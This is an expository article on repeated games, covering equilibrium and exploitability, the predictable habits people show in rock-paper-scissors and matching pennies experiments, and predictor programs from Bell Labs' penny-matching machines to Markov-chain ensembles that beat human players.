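# Algorithms that exploit predictable human play in repeated games

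## Repeated games, equilibrium and what it means to exploit a player

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times and can remember earlier rounds. People who play one against a computer often try to be unpredictable, but they often fail because their choices follow habits. A program that records those choices can detect the habits and use them to win. A program can also ignore its opponent and play a strategy that nobody can beat on average. Which of these two approaches to use is a recurring question in research on such programs. The terms for comparing them come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide.

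The comparison is easiest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is one of the smallest such games. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. Even wins a point if the pennies match, and Odd wins a point if they differ. The table gives Even's payoff; Odd's is the same number with the opposite sign.

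| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1 | +1 |

Rock-paper-scissors adds a third move and the possibility of a tie. It is usually scored +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, as in MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors*. The payoffs here are for the player who picks the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
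| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

No single move is safe in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always throws rock loses every round once the opponent notices. Players can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which chooses among the moves with set probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, a player can toss the penny instead of choosing which side to show. When players use mixed strategies, "payoff" means the average over many rounds.

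### Equilibrium and the value of a game

The central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can earn more by changing only their own strategy. John Nash, the mathematician who defined it, proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, provided that players may choose their moves at random.

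In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move wins, ties and loses equally often, so each earns 0 on average and neither player can gain by switching. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time and tails half the time, for the same reason.

Two-player zero-sum games have a further property that other games lack. Imagine that a player has to announce a mixed strategy in advance, and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. The most that the player can secure under this handicap is the value of the game. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the player's average payoff when the player uses strategy *x* and the opponent uses *y*, then, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) sets it out, the value *v* is

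*v* = max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The second equality is the minimax theorem. It means that a player loses nothing by announcing their strategy first, because the average payoff they can guarantee this way equals the one the opponent can hold them to when the opponent announces first. A rock-paper-scissors player who announces that they will play each move with probability one third still averages 0, the value of the game, as long as the individual throws stay secret. A player can therefore use an equilibrium strategy without any information about the opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's from another still form an equilibrium, so when a game has several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one the opponent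 has in mind.

This no longer holds outside zero-sum games, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) analyses a version in which both earn 25 if both defect; a lone defector earns 50 and leaves the cooperator with 12; and if both cooperate, each earns 32, 40 or 48, depending on the experimental group. After every round there is a 75% chance of another. It is an equilibrium for both players to defect always, and also for both to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever. A player can guarantee at least 25 a round by always defecting, but each earns at least 32 a round in the cooperative equilibrium. Knowing how the opponent plays is therefore valuable even if the opponent makes no mistakes.

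### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns most against one particular opponent strategy. Exploitability turns the idea around and measures how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who plays the best response to it:

exploitability of *x* = *v* − min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

An equilibrium strategy has exploitability 0. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads 60% of the time has exploitability 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 per round.

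A rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30% can be exploited by always playing paper. Paper beats rock, loses to scissors and ties with paper, so it earns 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points a round on average. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.10. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.10. Uniform play (a third of each move) earns 0 on average against the same player, which is ten points per hundred rounds less than always playing paper.

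Collecting those ten points carries a risk. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game. If the opponent switches to scissors, the program loses 1 a round, which wipes out the average profit from ten earlier rounds. Playing paper less often reduces the profit and the possible loss in the same proportion. If the program plays paper on a random fifth of the rounds and uniformly on the others, it earns an average of 0.02 a round from the original player and loses an average of at most 0.20 a round to one who has noticed the pattern, so the ratio is still ten to one. The bias is also hard to detect, because an edge this small can look like luck for a long time. The program would need roughly 280 rounds of always playing paper before an average profit of 0.10 stood two standard errors above zero.

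Exploitative play departs from equilibrium to earn more from a particular opponent's mistakes. It depends on an opponent model, which is the program's estimate of how that opponent will act in each situation. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) explain that equilibrium play guarantees a minimum expected payoff but forgoes profit against weak opponents, while a best response to a wrong model is itself highly exploitable.

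### Even totals and predictable moves

A player who throws rock, paper and scissors equally often can still be exploited if each throw depends on the result of the last one. The table shows what one such player does after throwing rock. The same rule applies after paper or scissors, with the throws shifted round the cycle.

| What happened to the rock | Rock next | Paper next | Scissors next | Best response |
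|---|---|---|---|---|
| It beat scissors | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper |
| It lost to paper | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Rock |
| It tied with rock | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Scissors |

The rule favours none of the three moves. Against an opponent who also favours none, the player makes each throw about a third of the time over a long match, so a program that only counted totals would have no pattern to exploit. A program that also used the last result could identify the most likely next throw in every round. In each row, the best response wins with probability 0.50 and loses with probability 0.25, for an average gain of 0.25 a round, which is two and a half times the gain available against the lopsided player.

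A strategy in a repeated game is a plan for every round that can depend on everything that has happened so far, not just a set of frequencies. To be unpredictable, a player therefore has to mix evenly after each possible history. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2019), an introduction for physics students, reviews research on responses that depend on earlier rounds.

A program or a person can also start from a guess about how the opponent thinks. In Gill and Rosokha's scheme, a level-0 player does not reason about the opponent and might, for example, throw rock out of habit. A level-1 player then best-responds to level 0 with paper, and a level-2 player best-responds to level 1 with scissors. Reasoning one step beyond an opponent means playing exactly one level higher. Going further can backfire, because the level-2 player's scissors lose to the level-0 player's rock.

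### Poker, where an equilibrium strategy can win

Much of the research uses heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and then five public cards are dealt face up in three stages, first three cards, then one, then one more. The players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold, which concedes the pot; call, which matches the opponent's bet (or check, if there is no bet to match); or raise. In the no-limit game, a bet can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. A player with poor cards can still win by bluffing, which means betting as if the cards were good to make the opponent fold. Before the deal, one player must bet a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large, and they swap these roles every hand. Researchers measure results in thousandths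 of a big blind won per hand, written mbb/game or mbb/hand. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game and that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb/game sizable.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that bluffing is an essential part of the optimal strategy in a toy version of poker with one betting round, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* recounts. To see why, suppose the pot holds 2 chips, all the cards are out, and a player bets 2 more with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent can fold or pay 2 for a chance to win 4, so calling breaks even when exactly a third of the bets are bluffs. The opponent should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than that, and always call if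 the bettor bluffs more often. At equilibrium, a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time, which makes bluffing break even too.

If the bettor bluffs too much, so that half the bets are bluffs, an opponent who notices and calls every time earns an average of 1 chip per bet. An opponent who sticks to the equilibrium and calls half the time earns nothing extra from the mistake, because a bluff against that calling rate does no worse than giving up.

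So far this is the same as rock-paper-scissors. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from a poker-training company, calls this kind of error a frequency mistake, which means playing an action that belongs in the equilibrium, but at the wrong rate. It distinguishes this from an expected-value mistake, which is an action that equilibrium play never takes and that loses money even if the opponent does not adapt. Rock-paper-scissors has no expected-value mistakes, because every throw earns 0 on average against uniform play. For the same reason, uniform play neither wins nor loses on average.

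Adding one bad move to rock paper scissors lets an equilibrium player profit from an opponent's mistakes. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) adds an inferior pair of scissors that works like the ordinary pair but loses to it. The equilibrium strategy still plays rock, paper and ordinary scissors a third of the time each, and never the inferior pair. Against this strategy, the inferior pair beats paper but loses to rock and ordinary scissors, so the equilibrium player gains an average of a third of a point whenever an opponent throws it, without having studied that opponent.

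Some actions in poker are always worse than an alternative, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand or folding a hand that cannot lose. Provost and colleagues observe that players need a strong understanding of the game to avoid such errors completely. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that in games more complex than rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy wins on average if the opponent ever chooses suboptimal actions. This guarantee assumes two players who take turns in each position, so that neither has a built-in advantage. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at two-player poker, relied on it. Its successor, Pluribus, used much of the same method in six-player games, where the guarantee no longer holds.

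The two kinds of mistake also explain why a match result is a poor measure of exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues point out that a player who throws rock nearly every time breaks even against one who mixes evenly, although anyone who noticed the pattern could beat the rock player nearly every time. They found the same problem in poker. Slumbot and Act1, two leading programs from a 2016 computer poker competition, finished within 20 mbb/game of each other head to head, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then tested each program against a search procedure that used its full action probabilities to look for profitable replies. The procedure won 4,020 mbb/game from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, more than four times what either would have lost by folding every hand.

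## How human play departs from randomness

People who play rock-paper-scissors tend to make the same kinds of mistakes as the imaginary players above, though usually milder ones. Researchers have looked for four patterns: favoring one move, habitually repeating or switching moves, choosing a move based on the last result, and choosing a move based on the opponent's last move.

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, describe an experiment with 360 students at Zhejiang University in China, divided into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group, and after playing, each player saw both throws and their own payoff. A loss earned 0 points, a tie earned 1, and a win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The students received cash in proportion to their points. Only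 the 2-point version is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the two players' points then add up to 2 in every round. In one of the 1.1-point groups, all six members settled on rock after 72 rounds and tied from then on, which earned each pair 2 points per round instead of the 1.1 they would have earned if one player had won. The researchers left that group out of their analysis.

### A preference for one move

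The remaining 354 players threw rock 36% of the time on average, paper 33% and scissors 32%. Always throwing paper against this average player would earn only 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04 a round. But individual players' share of rock ranged from 11% to 68%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 300 random throws. Someone who throws rock 68% of the time loses at least 0.36 a round to an opponent who always throws paper.

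A small lean towards rock turns up in other experiments too, although it is often too weak to rule out chance. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), 31 students played rock 35.6% of the time, which did not differ significantly from a third. Rock's position on the screen can't fully explain the lean. Wang and colleagues suggested that their own players may have favoured rock because it was the leftmost option, but in *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), the order of the options was shuffled for every player and every block of 40 games. In that experiment, 31 pairs of people played 480 games each, and rock was still the most-played move for 52% of the participants, compared with 15% for scissors.

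### Repeating, switching and the last result

Wang and colleagues found that players were more likely to repeat their last throw than to make either of the two possible switches. This tendency was strongest when a win was worth 1.1 points and weakened as wins became more valuable. Many of Moerel and colleagues' participants did the opposite, switching more often than the two thirds of the time expected from random play, whatever the last result had been. Because some people repeat too often and others switch too often, a program has to learn which habit it faces from each opponent's play.

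Players' next throws also depended on the result of the last round. In Wang and colleagues' data, winners were considerably more likely to repeat their throw than to switch to either of the other two. When a win was worth 2 points or more, losers were most likely to switch to the throw their last one would have beaten, such as from rock to scissors. This pattern is a form of win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss.

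Overall frequencies do not reveal such a rule, as with the imaginary player whose throws depended on the last result. The researchers modelled a player who has one set of probabilities after a win, another after a tie and a third after a loss. Each set gives the chances of repeating the last throw, moving up to the throw that beats it, or moving down to the throw it beats. The model still predicts that, in the long run, the player will make each throw a third of the time.

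The rule did affect the behaviour of whole groups. A group's throws drifted from slightly heavy on rock to slightly heavy on paper, then scissors, then rock again. The net drift averaged one full cycle every 32 to 56 rounds, depending on the payoff. When rock is common in a group, paper wins more often than usual, and because winners tend to repeat their throw, paper then becomes more common. Random play produces no steady drift, and a model in which players respond only to their own last throw predicted almost none. When the researchers put the measured response rates into their own model, it predicted 0.017 to 0.035 cycles per round, close to the observed 0.018 to 0.031.

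Zhou points out that the drift can arise simply because players repeat at different rates after different results, even if they don't prefer one direction of switching over the other. He also cautions that the model only describes these response rates and doesn't explain how people come to have them. They could be a by-product of a simpler learning process.

This experiment could not test how people respond to one steady opponent, because the computer reshuffled the pairs every round. Dyson and colleagues gave each student a single computer opponent for 225 rounds. In every block of 75, it threw each move 25 times in random order, so the students had nothing to gain by studying it. After a loss, the students switched moves more often than a random player would. After a tie, they tended to move up, for example from rock to paper. After a win, they leaned towards repeating their move, but the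 effect was not statistically significant. Students who had just moved up or down were also likely to move in the same direction again.

On this evidence, people are most predictable after losses and ties, but Wang and colleagues' players also had a clear habit after wins. Money may account for some of the difference, because Dyson and colleagues' students played for course credit that did not depend on their results. In *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, Forder and Dyson (2016) found that varying the value of wins and losses strengthened win-stay but left lose-shift unchanged. Dyson and colleagues also call some of their effects small, and note that an opponent who never punishes a habit provides a conservative test.

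A dependence on the last result is hard to distinguish from a dependence on the opponent's last move. Suppose a player repeats after a win, moves down after a loss and moves up after a tie. Each time, the player's next throw beats what the opponent just threw. For example, a player whose rock has lost to paper moves down to scissors, which beats paper. The imaginary player in the table of responses above follows this rule half the time. Dyson and colleagues noticed a version of it in their data. After the computer threw scissors, students were more likely to throw rock, regardless of what they had thrown themselves. A program can exploit the habit under either description. The distinction matters more to psychologists, because reacting to one throw takes less mental work than keeping track of results.

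### What people reveal to each other

Brockbank and Vul (2020), in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, studied 58 pairs of students, with each pair playing 300 rounds. If every player had thrown at random, the winner would have finished an average of 11.3 wins ahead. The actual average was 19.26, so some players must have had habits that their opponents exploited.

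The researchers then calculated how much an ideal opponent could have won from each habit. They sorted a player's throws by some feature of the preceding rounds, such as the player's own last move. For each possible history *x*, they calculated what the best response to the player's next throw would earn:

*g*(*x*) = max over *j* of Σ *p*(*i* | *x*) · *v*(*i*, *j*).

The sum runs over the player's possible throws *i*. *p*(*i* | *x*) is how often the player throws *i* after history *x*, and *v*(*i*, *j*) is +1 if reply *j* beats *i*, 0 if they tie and −1 if *j* loses. Averaging *g* over the histories and multiplying by 300 gives the lead an ideal opponent could expect in a full match.

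An ideal opponent who used only the overall frequencies of players' throws would have built a larger lead than the average winner did. Players' throws depended more on their own last move than on their opponent's. The last result predicted the next switch better than either of those moves predicted the next throw. The most predictive history combined the last result with whether the player had just repeated, moved up or moved down.

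### Entropy as a measure of predictability

In a second analysis of the same matches, Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, also measured predictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a player makes move *i* with probability *p*(*i*), the entropy of the next move, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*).

Entropy is 0 when the next move is certain and highest when all moves are equally likely, at 1 bit for two moves and log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, for three. For habits that depend on earlier rounds, the measure is the average entropy of the next move after each possible history, weighted by how often that history occurs. The gap between this average and the maximum is the information gain, which measures how much the history helps to predict the next move.

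Consider a matching-pennies player who shows the opposite side from last time in 60% of rounds. Heads and tails come up equally often in the long run, so the totals give the full 1 bit. But an opponent who remembers the last round can predict the next side 60% of the time, and the entropy is then

*H* = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.

The sequence is less than 3% short of perfect unpredictability, but an opponent who always bets that the player will switch gains an average of 0.20 a round. Always betting on heads gains the same amount against a player who shows heads 60% of the time.

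A sequence can have almost the entropy of a random one and still be well worth exploiting, because the shortfall in entropy grows with the square of the bias, while the opponent's gain grows in proportion to the bias. If the more likely side has probability 0.5 + *d*, where *d* is small, the opponent gains 2*d* a round, but the entropy falls short by only about 2.9*d*² bits. A player who switches 55% of the time still loses 0.10 a round, half as much as before, but the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its earlier value, or 0.007 bits.

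In rock-paper-scissors, entropy also does not depend on which moves the player favours. Brockbank and Vul compare a player who throws 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors with one who throws 60% rock, 10% paper and 30% scissors. Both have an entropy of about 1.30 bits. The best reply to each is paper, which earns 0.50 a round against the first player but 0.30 against the second, who throws scissors more often.

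More complex histories gave more information about the students' next moves. Some of this information overlapped with that from simpler patterns, because someone who favours rock overall also favours it after most histories. Brockbank and Vul subtracted this overlap and found that the complex patterns still added some information.

Both measures have a second problem. They are calculated as if a player's frequencies over 300 recorded throws were true habits, but even a perfectly random player's counts would be uneven by chance. An ideal opponent would appear to gain a lead of about 15 wins over such a player from overall frequencies. This apparent lead grows to about 25 wins when the throws are sorted by three possible histories, and to about 44 with nine. The high ranking of the most complex patterns is therefore less certain. The comparison between a player's own last move, the opponent's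 last move and the last result is safer, because each has three possible histories.

Predicting throws in advance guards better against this kind of luck. Moerel and colleagues used a Markov chain, a simple model that estimates the next move from what followed similar moves before. Given between 5 and 100 previous games, it predicted most participants' throws correctly more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

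The students exploited only some of the predictable patterns in their opponents' play. In Brockbank and Vul's second analysis, two fairly simple patterns helped to explain who finished ahead and by how much: a player's overall tendency to repeat, move up or move down, and the player's response to the opponent's last move. The students mostly failed to exploit more complex patterns, which leaves an opportunity for programs that can keep a full record of the match.

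### Evidence that people can play almost randomly

People who try to imitate coin flips usually produce too few long runs and too many alternations. Sundvall and Dyson (2022) recount in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* that Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found that people playing a two-choice zero-sum game against each other came noticeably closer to randomness than people asked to produce random sequences without an opponent. A game gives people feedback and a reason to be unpredictable, and it spares them from having to decide what "random" means. But it doesn't remove every pattern. Brockbank and Vul cite the follow-up experiments in Budescu and Rapoport's *Subjective randomization in one‐and two‐person games* (1994) as evidence that people's mistaken ideas of randomness still shape their choices when predictability is a disadvantage.

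Sundvall and Dyson's own results are some of the best evidence for near-random play. In their first experiment, 40 people played blocks of 90 rounds, some of them against a computer that threw at random. Against that opponent, the group as a whole had no significant tendency to repeat, move up or move down after a win, a loss or a tie. This is striking because a random opponent can't exploit predictable play. By contrast, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, mention macaques that ended up making the same choice over 90% of the time against a random computer opponent.

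Individual players' habits can cancel out in the group result. If one matching-pennies player repeats their last side 70% of the time and another switches 70% of the time, together they repeat half the time, as random players would. Yet each would lose an average of 0.40 a round to an opponent who knew their habit. Sundvall and Dyson tested each participant separately and found people with opposite habits. The table shows how many there were in the random-opponent block where wins and losses were worth less.

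| Last result | Repeated too often | Switched too often | No detectable bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 6 | 13 | 21 |
| Loss | 8 | 11 | 21 |
| Tie | 7 | 4 | 29 |

After any given result, at least half the participants had no detectable bias. But only 9 of the 40 had none after all three results, and only 11 in the block with higher stakes. Some of the apparent biases are bound to be due to chance, because the researchers ran nine tests on each person. At the 5% significance level they used, though, at most 18 of 40 random players would show a bias by chance on average, fewer than the 31 and 29 participants who showed at least one in the two blocks.

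A person's habits, such as win-stay, can also change with the opponent. In *Deliberately making miskates* (Zhang, Huynh and Dyson, 2023), people played matching pennies against one computer that often showed the same side many times in a row and another that often alternated. They repeated their choice after 80% of their wins against the first, but after only 37% against the second, where switching was the better reply. Brockbank and Vul go further and argue that many of the patterns come from trying to outwit an opponent rather than from trying and failing to be random. If they are right, habits measured against a random computer or a reshuffled group may not predict well how the same people would play against an opponent who adapts.

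Averaging over time can hide habits, just as averaging over people can. Arai and colleagues analysed 298 people who each played 300 rounds against a program that kept learning from their throws. Over whole games, the average response rates were close to a third, as in many earlier experiments. The researchers then looked at short stretches of play to test whether each player followed any of 54 simple rules, such as "move up after a win", in more concentrated bursts than if the same rounds were shuffled. Many players did, and different players favoured different sets of rules.

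Arai and colleagues concluded that people imitate randomness by switching abruptly between rules every few rounds. As evidence, they found that players' results against the program improved sharply around the times they seemed to change rules, when the program's model of them became outdated. The exact timing of these changes is uncertain because the detection method produced many false alarms when tested on simulated players with known rule changes. If they are right, a program that weighs all 300 rounds equally would miss much of the pattern, while one that relies on recent rounds would have few examples to learn from before the player changed rules again.

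## Programs that predict the next move from past moves

In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built some of the first machines to exploit human habits. The machines played matching pennies and relied on recent rounds because their memory, made of relays (electrically operated switches), could store little else. David Hagelbarger named his machine SEER. In the abstract of his paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, he suggested that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment might be useful to a telephone company, which served large numbers of people whose needs kept changing. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays.

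### Two penny-matching machines

Both machines took the side that wins when the pennies match, so they could win by predicting the opponent's choice and copying it. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machines worked. SEER tracked three facts, which together gave eight possible states: whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its own choice, and whether it had won the last round. Each state had a counter that went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when changing would have won. The counters stopped at +3 and −3, which kept old rounds from outweighing recent ones for long.

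SEER also stored the results of its last two rounds in each state. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

Shannon's machine used the same eight situations but defined them by the player's wins and choices. For each situation, it stored only whether the player had repeated the previous choice or switched each of the last two times it came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that the player would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random, as it did at the start of a match before finding any pattern. The table shows what its memory might hold partway through a match.

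| Player's round before last | Player then | Player's last round | What the player did next, the last two times | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | repeated | won | repeated, repeated | Expects a repeat |
| Won | repeated | lost | switched, switched | Expects a switch |
| Won | switched | won | repeated, switched | Random |
| Won | switched | lost | switched, switched | Expects a switch |
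| Lost | repeated | won | repeated, repeated | Expects a repeat |
| Lost | repeated | lost | switched, repeated | Random |
| Lost | switched | won | repeated, repeated | Expects a repeat |
| Lost | switched | lost | repeated, switched | Random |

Suppose this player wins a round with heads, switches to tails and loses. The fourth row applies, so the machine predicts a switch back to heads and shows heads. If the player stays with tails, they win and the fourth row changes to "switched, repeated", so the machine will choose at random the next time that situation comes up. In the next round, the fifth row applies because the player has lost, repeated and won, and the machine shows tails.

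Shannon's machine stored two responses for each of eight situations, which required only 16 bits of memory. According to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone, that was enough to beat all comers. The Bell Labs machines played against colleagues at the laboratory, so this is closer to an anecdote than to a controlled trial.

Hagelbarger and Shannon's colleagues also built a third machine to referee a match between the first two. Over several thousand rounds, Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rewrote both as software and ran ten matches of 200 rounds. SEER led three matches after 50 rounds, but Shannon's machine led all ten after 100 and won them by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. Breazu's team attributes the even start to the machines' empty memories, which left both choosing mostly at random.

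Shannon's machine probably won because it adapted faster. If an opponent reversed a habit, it needed two examples to start predicting the new one. A SEER counter that had reached +3 needed four to turn negative and do the same. But the matches only show that Shannon's machine beat SEER. Its faster adaptation may help less against people, whose habits may last longer than those of a machine that changes its predictions after two rounds.

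### Counting what follows each context

With more memory, a program can keep a count of everything an opponent has done. A Markov predictor assumes that the next throw depends only on the last *m* throws, where *m* is the order of the predictor:

Pr(next throw | all earlier throws) = Pr(next throw | last *m* throws).

Those last *m* throws are the context. The program looks up every earlier point in the match where the same context occurred, counts which throws followed it, predicts the most common one and plays the throw that beats it. Suppose an opponent has made these 14 throws (R for rock, P for paper, S for scissors):

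R P S R R P S S R P P S R P

The totals are five rocks, five papers and four scissors, which hardly help. A predictor of order 1 sorts the same throws by the one that came before:

| Last throw | Rock next | Paper next | Scissors next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Scissors | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The opponent's latest throw was paper. In earlier rounds, scissors followed paper three times out of four, so the program predicts scissors and plays rock.

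| Context | Earlier occurrences | What followed | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | Scissors 3, paper 1 | Rock |
| R P | 3 | Scissors 2, paper 1 | Rock |
| S R P | 1 | Paper 1 | Scissors |
| P S R P | 0 | Nothing | Random |

The three-throw context leads to a different reply based on only one example, and the four-throw context has never occurred before. A longer match provides more examples, but the number of possible contexts triples with each extra throw. Over 300 rounds, each one-throw context comes up about 100 times on average, each three-throw context about 11 times, and each five-throw context about once. Real players produce some contexts much more often than others, so the program collects examples of those faster.

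Predictors that use longer contexts take more rounds to learn, but they can predict some patterns that shorter contexts can't. Consider a player who cycles through R R P P S S. After a rock, the next throw is rock half the time and paper half the time, so a predictor of order 1 can't reliably predict it. The last two throws always determine the next one. For example, two rocks always lead to paper, and a rock followed by a paper always leads to another paper. A predictor of order 2 therefore wins every round once it has learned the cycle.

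The throw that beats the most likely move isn't always the best response. If a program uses only the same player's last throw, rock and paper are equally likely to come next. The program could predict paper and play scissors, which would win half the time and lose half the time. Playing paper instead would win half the time and tie the rest, for an average of 0.50 a round. A program can therefore choose better by calculating the average payoff of each reply from all three counts.

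A program can also learn more from a short match by describing the throws differently. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* (2011), a guide by a competitor in online programming contests, describes each throw only as a repeat, a move up or a move down from the one before. In the 14-throw example, the opponent moved up in 10 of the 13 changes between rounds, repeated in the other 3 and never moved down. This puts all 13 changes in one row of counts instead of splitting them across three. It only helps if the opponent treats the three throws alike, which someone who especially favors rock does not.

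A program can also vary the length of its context. Breazu and colleagues built a predictor for matching pennies that starts with the last round as its context and adds earlier rounds until the context has occurred at most once before. It then uses the longest context for which a repeat and a switch are not equally common. Data-compression programs use a similar method, called prediction by partial matching. The new predictor beat both Bell Labs designs in all of its 200-round matches, with average scores of 112.6 to 87.4 against SEER and 113.7 to 86.3 against Shannon's machine.

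In the ten matches against Shannon's machine, the predictor most often used a context of three rounds, for 671 of 2,000 predictions. It used a context of five only 12 times. In 191 rounds it found nothing useful and chose at random. This method can base a prediction on a single earlier example. In the rock-paper-scissors example above, it would follow the context of three throws and play scissors.

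### Choosing among predictors by recent success

No single context length suits every opponent, so many programs run several predictors at once. After each round, the program uses the opponent's throw to score every predictor, including those it did not use. It then follows the one with the best record.

Programs differ in how much weight they give a predictor's older results. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* describes one method that adds up all past results and another that also multiplies every score by about 0.9 after each round, so that a result from ten rounds ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. A third method, which resets a predictor's score to zero after any loss, reacts fastest when an opponent changes strategy, but an opponent can disrupt it by occasionally playing at random.

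Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested a combination of this kind on people in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. (The lead author is not the Wang of the 2014 experiment, though both teams worked at Zhejiang University.) Their program contained Markov predictors of orders 1 to 5 and scored each +1 for a round it would have won, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Before each round, the program added up each predictor's score over the last five rounds (the "focus length") and played the move chosen by the predictor with the highest total. A second version had predictors of orders 1 to 10 and a focus length of ten.

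An example in the paper shows the effect of a short focus length. After eight rounds, the order-1 predictor has four wins and two losses, while the order-4 predictor has three of each. But over the last five rounds, the order-1 predictor has broken even and the order-4 predictor has three more wins than losses, so the program switches to order 4.

Fifty-two students each played 300 rounds against one of the two versions. They knew that their opponent was an AI program, wrote down each of their throws, and received cash in proportion to their points. The program beat more than 95% of them, and one student who beat it won by only 4. In its most one-sided match, the program won 198 rounds, tied 55 and lost 47.

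The program's average margin was 37.4 wins against the 41 students who faced the first version and 35.6 against the 11 who faced the second. Both are about 0.12 points a round, a little more than the 0.10 that can be won from a player who throws rock 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly. The average margin is well above the roughly 11 wins that would separate two random players by luck alone over 300 rounds, but the margins in several of the program's individual victories are not.

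It is less clear that combining the predictors helped. For the 11 students who faced the ten-predictor version, the researchers also reported what each predictor would have scored alone:

| Predictor | Average lead over 300 rounds |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | 25.0 |
| Order 2 | 40.1 |
| Order 3 | 44.7 |
| Order 4 | 47.7 |
| Order 5 | 38.4 |
| Order 6 | 33.1 |
| Order 7 | 26.7 |
| Order 8 | 9.6 |
| Order 9 | 7.3 |
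| Order 10 | 20.5 |
| Combination of all ten | 35.6 |

Four of the fixed-length predictors did better on average than the combination. The order-4 predictor would have beaten all 11 students and outscored the combination against nine of them. The argument for combining predictors is that the best order ranged from 1 to 10 depending on the student, and nobody knew beforehand that order 4 would do so well. Wang and colleagues also report that single predictors beat most people but not everyone.

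Another reason for caution about the single scores is that the students were responding to the combination's throws and might have played differently against the order-4 predictor. Five or ten rounds is also a very short record for choosing among predictors, since a poor one can easily lead by luck. The researchers suggest testing other focus lengths, or using the first part of a match to narrow the choice to two or three predictors.

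### Opponents who also predict

A predictor that always plays the throw with the best prospects is predictable. An opponent who knows the method can run it on their own past throws to work out the program's next throw, then beat it. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an essay by a hobbyist who writes such programs, gives the example of a player who has usually thrown rock in some situation. The program will play paper, so the player should now throw scissors.

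One defence is to add randomness. The essay describes a program that picks one of the opponent's past throws at random and plays whatever beats it. Against a player who throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, it plays paper 40% of the time, scissors 30% and rock 30%. This mixture is hard to detect or exploit, but its average score is only 0.01 a round, a tenth of what always playing paper would score. Against a player who repeats rock, paper, scissors forever, its average score is zero because that player uses each throw equally often.

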